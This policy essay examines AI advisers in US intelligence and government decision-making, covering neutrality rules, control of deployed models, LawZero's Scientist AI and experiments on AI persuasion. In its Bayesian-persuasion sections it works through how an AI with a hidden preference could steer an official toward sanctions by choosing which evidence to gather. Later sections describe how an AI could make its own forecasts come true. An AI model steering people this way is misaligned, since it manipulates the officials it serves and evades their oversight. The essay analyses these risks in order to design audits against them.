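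Other contributors worry more about moving too slowly. Schlickenmaier, in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, warns that without radical change the intelligence agencies may become obsolete before they know it. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes collecting, analyzing and distributing intelligence all at once instead of in the traditional sequence. That would suit the ambassador with half an hour to spare, but it would remove the pause in which a colleague at another agency could object. Yet the agencies cannot protect dissent just by staying slow, because officials who cannot get a quick answer from the CIA will probably ask a less careful chatbot.

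### The federal neutrality rules

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which set two principles for the language models agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, much as Directive 203 requires of analysts. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan tools. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

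Under that exception, an official may ask for a partisan answer and get one. The order also does not prohibit policy recommendations. A model that advised every president to bomb Iran, regardless of party, could satisfy the neutrality principle while breaking Kent's rule each time.

Guidance followed in December. Under the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), agencies must write the two principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. Vendors have to supply:

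- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, its data or the system around it
- resources for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency may ask for more information, including the standing instructions that govern a model's answers and the results of bias tests. One test suggested in the guidance uses pairs of prompts on political subjects, which would detect a model that treated the two parties differently. It might miss a preference for military force or for diplomacy that the model showed to officials of both parties. Agencies are encouraged but not required to apply the guidance to national security systems, so its coverage is weakest for the models most relevant to intelligence. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

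Hickok supports the aim of neutral AI but doubts that the guidance will achieve it. Vendors can test their own products and choose how much to disclose, and the requirement to revise existing contracts only "to the extent practicable" lets the largest suppliers avoid complying. Her main example is Grok, whose use the administration kept expanding even though it had produced conspiratorial claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa and questioned the death toll of the Holocaust. If an agency enforces a neutrality rule against only some companies, the rule becomes a way to choose suppliers.

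Some of her criticism goes further than the text supports. She objects that complaints go to the vendor, but the guidance also requires agencies to set up their own process for users to report violations. The more serious gap is that it does not specify who must investigate those reports. She also argues that language models have no mechanism for determining whether something is true, but an agency can measure how often a model's answers are right without settling that question.

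The order does not specify who decides whether an answer is ideological. After the leaders of the National Intelligence Council contradicted the president about Venezuela, Gabbard's office said they had politicized their work. An agency head could make the same complaint about a model that reached the same finding, and demand a correction. Under the guidance, agencies are to make compliance a condition of payment and may end the contract of a vendor that refuses to take corrective action. A company that does a lot of business with the government would have more reason to comply than Collins did.

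### Who can change the adviser

In June 2026 Trump replaced the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially modifying a system the government depends on unless the government knows and approves. It orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year.

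The clause resulted from the dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's models for "all lawful purposes", and designated it a supply-chain risk after it refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and the company sued. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* identifies two questions in the dispute: who controls a system once it is in use, and what that system may lawfully do. Ellis told the April audience that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to constrain it.

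The government has a good argument for protecting its models from developers. An unelected developer that could quietly change a model used at the CIA could change what the president hears about a war. But the memorandum protects the model only from outsiders. It requires AI to be steerable, which it defines as "the ability to shape the internal behavior of a system" toward given objectives, and the people who steer it will work for the agency head. If an agency head could steer a human analyst in this way, the analyst would be politicized.

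The memorandum does forbid agencies to "embed ideological bias" and holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but these officials would also be the ones best placed to introduce such bias. Small Wars Journal calls the language on accountability strong and the enforcement thin. EPIC, a civil-liberties group, makes a similar complaint about constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, saying that agencies get little guidance on how to protect them.

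The future of Directive 505 is also uncertain. Its rules on managing risk were based on the Biden policy that Trump rescinded, and the June memorandum required agencies to align their guidance with the new policy. New testing methods and a strategy for managing AI risk were due by early October 2026. The duties to label AI content and keep analysts accountable do not depend on the old policy, but the Director could revise them.

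### Replacing tenure, dissent and the ombuds

Gabbard had to dismiss two people to change the leadership of the National Intelligence Council, and the press reported the dismissals within a day or so. An agency could change a model's conclusions about Venezuela by adding a sentence to the model's standing instructions, such as one telling it to treat migration as a hostile act by the Maduro government. The agency would not have to dismiss anyone, and officials who used the model might not notice the change.

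The nearest equivalent of tenure for a model would be a rule that an office can't change the instructions of a model it relies on for assessments without outside approval. Each change would be recorded with its date, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible. The agency would also keep a working copy of the earlier version, so that an inspector could ask both versions the same question and publish any difference in their answers. Gabbard could remove Collins from the council, but a model is easier to protect in this respect because the preserved copy would still produce the judgment an official disliked.

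Dissent could come from another company's model, if it worked from the same evidence and the official received both answers. The June memorandum's instruction to buy from several vendors would make this easier, although it is meant to keep agencies from depending on any one of them. A disagreement between models would help an official only if someone explained it. Analysts would also need the right to attach their own objection to an AI assessment. Directive 505 lets them challenge and reject a model's output, but an official who questions the model directly may never hear from them.

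An ombuds reviewing an AI assistant would need access to its instructions, logs and old versions, and the authority to rerun questions. Directive 505 provides some of this by requiring audits, a central register of models, and procedures for reporting misuse, anonymously where appropriate. But each agency audits its own systems, and the results go to its own staff. An AI auditor inside the agency would therefore have the same weakness as the human ombuds, who also reports to the agency under review.

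Congress and the courts would be responsible for outside scrutiny, as they were over Venezuela. In 2027, Himes's committee could ask an AI company whether an agency had altered the answers of the company's model. On November 20, 2026, Trump ordered federal contractors to notify the White House immediately of congressional requests about their work for the executive branch. Contractors must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). The administration could therefore learn of the committee's question before the company answered, and could block part of the answer.

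## How an AI could steer a decision with evidence alone

An AI adviser that never recommended a policy could still steer an official toward one by choosing what to investigate and what to report. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and several colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would have no reason to do this. It would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to answer questions. Its only "actions" would be to compute how probable the answers are.

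### An adviser with no stake in the outcome

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues write that earlier researchers who discussed "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, mostly looked for ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed. They instead want to train a system that is unlikely to develop preferences. Bengio launched a Montreal nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. Canada and Germany have since promised up to $300 million, according to PR Newswire's *LawZero 获加拿大与德国最高 3 亿美元联合资助承诺*.

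*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two main parts. An estimator gives the probability that a statement is true, and a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments for the estimator to check. LawZero expects to use the system mainly to monitor other AI and to help researchers, but one of the sample questions is whether a policy will decrease carbon emissions. The answer would be a conditional forecast, which Sherman Kent's rule allows.

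Two features of the training are meant to keep the estimator neutral. The first, called contextualization, records most text as someone's claim. The estimator would learn that Curveball said Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, but would treat whether they existed as an open question. If a hundred papers repeated his story, the estimator would mostly learn who had repeated it. This works only if the papers identify their source, which intelligence reports often hide.

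The second feature is consequence invariance, meaning that training never rewards the estimator for what happens after someone uses its answers. Unlike a chatbot whose training on people's ratings encourages sycophancy, the estimator learns only from how well its probabilities fit a fixed set of data, so its training doesn't reward pleasing an official or bringing about sanctions. Human analysts have careers, agencies and opinions to protect, whereas the estimator, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), "has no stake in the outcomes its predictions bring about".

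In July 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument that this kind of training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous estimator. The probability is at most the largest share of dangerous estimators at any given level of accuracy, multiplied by the factor by which training could increase that share. For illustration, if one estimator in a billion were dangerous and training could multiply that share by a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. LawZero describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and has proposed experiments to test them.

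Bengio and colleagues' argument gives less assurance about policy advice than about catastrophes. It concerns harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but an adviser who shades one estimate from 22 to 18 percent makes only one small error. They also assume that nobody selected the training data to steer the system's conclusions, and they do not try to cover deliberate misuse.

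Fornasiere and colleagues think only the estimator has to be neutral. They allow the generator to produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator will check them. The check should catch false statements, but a one-sided selection of true statements is harder to catch.

### The prosecutor who never lies

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both initially think guilt is 30 percent likely, and the judge convicts if the probability reaches 50 percent. The prosecutor decides what to investigate, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

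If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. He can get more convictions from a worse investigation, one that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty but also does so for a share x of innocent defendants. When the result points to guilt, the judge calculates the probability of guilt as

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x)

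This reaches 0.5 only if 0.7x is no more than 0.3, so x can be at most 3/7. The prosecutor chooses exactly 3/7. His investigation then implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60. She knows how he designed the investigation, but she still convicts because each defendant it implicates is 50 percent likely to be guilty.

No other investigation would produce more than 60 convictions. The judge's probabilities of guilt must average out to the 30 percent she started with, and she convicts only when the probability is at least 50 percent, so she can convict in at most 30/50, or 60 percent, of cases.

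The investigation also doesn't help the judge. If she acquitted everyone, she would be right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is still right about only 70 defendants, 30 of them guilty and 40 innocent. She would do better if she could commit in advance to a stricter standard, because the prosecutor would then have to investigate more carefully.

| Probability of guilt the judge requires | Innocent defendants implicated, out of 70 | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
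|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 60 | 70 |
| 75% | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| 90% | about 3 | about 33 | about 97 |

An AI could do the same to an official considering sanctions on Tarvia for selling missile parts. She thinks it 30 percent likely that Tarvia's president approved the sales, and will impose sanctions if that probability reaches 50 percent. The AI favors sanctions and has time to check one thing. The president's bank records would show for certain whether he approved the sales, and would lead to sanctions in 30 of 100 such cases. The AI instead checks whether his aides met the trading companies. The aides certainly met them if he approved the sales, and had a 3 in 7 chance of meeting them on other business if he did not. In 60 of 100 cases the AI finds a meeting, reports it, correctly puts the probability at 50 percent and recommends nothing, and the official imposes sanctions. An AI that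 opposed sanctions would only need to avoid finding new evidence, because the official does not plan to impose them on what she knows now.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a persuader can do equally well by replacing any investigation with one whose results amount to a "recommended action" that the listener always follows. A ban on recommendations therefore changes what the AI writes, but not necessarily how often the listener chooses what the AI prefers.

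The example assumes that the AI has a preference and controls everything new that the official learns. She could stop it from steering her by ordering the bank records herself. The example also assumes that the AI cannot distort or conceal what it finds, and that the official reasons correctly and knows how often the AI's check misleads. Her reasoning and knowledge give her more protection than real officials can expect. If she wrongly believed that innocent meetings happened only one time in seven, the same report would raise her estimate to 75 percent when the correct figure was 50.

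A Scientist AI would avoid the simplest version of this problem, because its estimator has no preference and is supposed to draw on all its data for every answer. But people would still decide which data it has, which questions to ask and which answers to release. A developer or agency head who wanted sanctions could use a neutral estimator to make a one-sided case for them.

The design includes a filter for withholding answers. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The estimator puts the chance at 55 percent, but the system then estimates a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so it gives no answer. That is sensible for toxins, but people disagree about which policies are harmful. If the designers listed war as a harm, the filter might withhold a forecast that a strike would succeed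 and release one that it would fail. The official would see only honest forecasts, but most of them would discourage a strike. The designers would at least have to write down the list of harms, so outsiders could ask to see it.

### How much facts persuade

Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, ordinary people do not weigh evidence perfectly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each person talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

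Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted people's views 8.3 points more than a control group's. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted them by 10.6 points, the most of any strategy tested. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than those told only to be persuasive, and tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

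The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Only 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model and method produced about 22 claims per conversation, roughly 30 percent of them inaccurate. The errors seem to be a side effect of producing so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

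*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with people in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and researched them in advance. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching. The people being persuaded could hardly tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate.

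Effects this large may not last or apply to every question. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. People with settled views also move less. In another study, described in Scientific American, chatbots shifted the preferences of more than 2,000 Americans between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump by only a couple of points. But an official deciding on sanctions this afternoon may have no settled view of Tarvia, and the effect only has to last until she decides.

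These models were instructed to persuade, which an evidence-only adviser would not be, but AI can also influence people without such instructions. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), an experiment with 2,004 people, AI-written summaries of search results changed readers' support for health policies. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), a month-long field experiment, gave patients a chatbot to use before they saw a doctor. The chatbot's advice leaned away from medication and toward diagnostic tests, and the doctors' decisions shifted in the same directions. More testing may have been good medicine, so the experiment doesn't show that the influence was harmful. An AI could likewise influence an official who never uses it, through an aide who does.

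Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial with government officials. The closest work is Marsh (2026), *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, a report for the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch that combines information requests with small tests of models. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had spoken of using chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking. When AlgorithmWatch requested information, his ministry replied that he does not use them "in his capacity as Digital Minister". If ministries treat such use as separate from official duties, outsiders will learn little about how chatbots affect policy.

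### One model in many offices

A human analyst's blind spot usually affects one office, but a government could use the same AI model in every office. If the State Department, the Treasury and the Pentagon each send the official a memo saying that Tarvia's president approved the sales, she may think that three departments have reached the same conclusion. If each memo has an 80 percent chance of being right and the departments worked independently, three matching memos should raise her estimate from 30 percent to about 96 percent, but only to 63 percent if all three copied one model's answer.

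A shared model can also make people's decisions more alike. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 people made choices in 30 areas, including support for public policies. The AI worded its advice to suit each person's first inclination, but the conversations still made people's decisions more similar, by 0.22 standard deviations. More agreement is an improvement if the AI is right, but in a government it also leaves fewer people who might notice the AI's mistakes.

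An AI's speed makes its mistakes harder to catch. The conversations in the 2026 experiments lasted about 14 minutes. An official who spent five minutes checking each of 37 claims would need about three hours. Spot checks are quicker but unreliable: if 7 of 22 claims are wrong and she checks 3 at random, there is about a 30 percent chance that all 3 are correct.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

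A forecast can alter the event it predicts. Suppose Washington will start moving its aircraft out of Tarvia if the AI puts the chance that Tarvia will close the airfield at 50 percent or more. If the aircraft stay, the chance is 20 percent. If they start to leave, Tarvia has less reason to keep the airfield open, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Forecasts of 20 percent and 80 percent would therefore both be correct, and by choosing between them the AI would also choose whether the aircraft stay.

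Some warnings prevent the event they predict. If Washington would send an envoy only after a forecast of 50 percent or more, and the envoy would cut the risk from 80 percent to 20 percent, any single figure the AI gave would be wrong.

An AI that gained from accurate forecasts might learn to make its forecasts come true. LawZero compares this to a Brazilian World Cup player who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game. Consequence invariance is meant to remove that incentive during training. In one version, the system only answers questions of the form "if you were to give this forecast, how likely would the event be?" Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that getting accurate answers to such questions is an open problem.

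Training does not determine which forecast to release when more than one would be correct. Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the one closest to 50 percent, their rule cannot decide the airfield example, where the forecasts are equally close.

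It is better to give an official both figures, a 20 percent chance of closure if the aircraft stay and an 80 percent chance if they leave. She can then choose a policy knowing how each option affects the risk. This works when the outcome depends on her own decision. It works less well if the forecast reaches other people. In 2007, publishing the finding that pressure had worked on Iran weakened that pressure. If many offices use the same model, several governments and banks could act on the same forecast on the same day.

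### Testing the remedies

An agency could require the same conditional forecasts for every option, including doing nothing. For Tarvia, with invented figures, the official might receive this:

| Option | Chance that sales fall by half within six months | Chance that the airfield closes within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the state bank | 70% | 50% |
| Sanction the trading companies | 40% | 10% |
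| Protest privately | 5% | 2% |
| Do nothing | 3% | 2% |

With this format, the AI cannot describe only the benefits of one option and only the drawbacks of another. But the choice of columns can still steer the decision. If a third column showed that the embargoed state would probably find another supplier within a year whatever Washington did, both kinds of sanctions would look much less useful. The official's staff should therefore choose the columns before anyone sees the figures. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor could fill in such a table honestly and keep his advantage, which comes from the weak investigation behind the numbers. The AI should also list what each figure is based on and what stronger evidence it could have checked but did not.

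A second AI, assigned to find the best evidence against the first one's conclusion, could help with that problem. A defense lawyer who could order another test would ruin the prosecutor's plan, because the judge is exactly 50 percent sure of guilt when she convicts and any new doubt would make her acquit. The second AI might similarly ask for the president's bank records, though it would not help if neither model had access to them.

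Two models that give long answers would also give the official twice as much to check. Making more claims persuades people whether or not the claims are accurate, so the agency should give both models the same short length limit. In the 2026 experiments, a limit on length and speed removed the AI's advantage over the coached debaters, but the AI was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world.

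Scoring forecasts against events reveals many errors, but it would not reveal the prosecutor's steering. When his results imply a 50 percent chance of guilt, half the defendants are guilty, and when they imply zero, none are. His Brier score, the measure of forecast error used in several of the AI experiments, is 0.15. The judge would score 0.21, which is worse, if she said 30 percent every time. His forecasts beat hers, but she reaches just as many wrong verdicts with his investigation as without it. The score compares a forecast with the truth, not with the forecast that better evidence would have allowed. An agency could measure that gap by giving a sample of old cases to a team with access to everything. It can never directly score the forecasts for options that the official rejected, because nobody sees what those options would have done.

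Auditors can catch an AI that tailors its evidence to an official's stated preference by repeating a question and changing only that preference. This test would miss an AI that always favors sanctions, because it would select the same evidence every time. Auditors should therefore also vary the probability at which the official says she will act. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates 10 innocent defendants when the judge requires a 75 percent probability of guilt and 30 when she requires 50 percent. Similarly, an AI that favors sanctions would stop looking for evidence once its estimate reached the official's threshold. An honest investigator would be most likely to continue at that point, because one more piece of evidence could easily change the decision.

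Audits need to measure what people decide as well as what the AI writes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, an auditor who read the flattering wording would have expected people to move further in the direction they already leaned, but they did not. A change in someone's views also does not show whether the AI informed or manipulated them. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, propose a benchmark for separating beneficial from harmful influence. An agency would need a standard of this kind, because good evidence is supposed to change people's minds.

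### An openly labeled recommendation

If an AI can steer a decision without recommending anything, it may be better for it to state which option it favors. An official who knows that the AI favors sanctions can ask for the case against them, look for missing evidence and discount what she reads. An AI that presents itself as neutral does not give her that warning, which is Pielke's objection to stealth advocacy. People also do not simply obey open advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees chose a pension portfolio and then saw an AI's recommendation. Those who revised their choice typically made only about half of the recommended change and added changes of their own.

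However, a label may not make bad advice less influential. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced correct choices by almost 30 percentage points. It was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Participants could have found the right answer by comparing the funds, but an official judging Tarvia has no such easy check. An open recommendation also brings back the risk that the official will rely too heavily on the AI, and the official still can't see what evidence the AI left out.

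The label is probably more useful to people who review the decision later. An inspector could count how often a model recommended sanctions over a year and reopen those cases to see what evidence it had left out. If the model made no recommendations, the inspector would first have to work out which policy, if any, it favored.

For a system like Scientist AI, the label would have to state who chose its data, who wrote its list of harms, and what those people wanted the official to do. LawZero says the estimator could predict whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle. It would therefore have no recommendation of its own to disclose.
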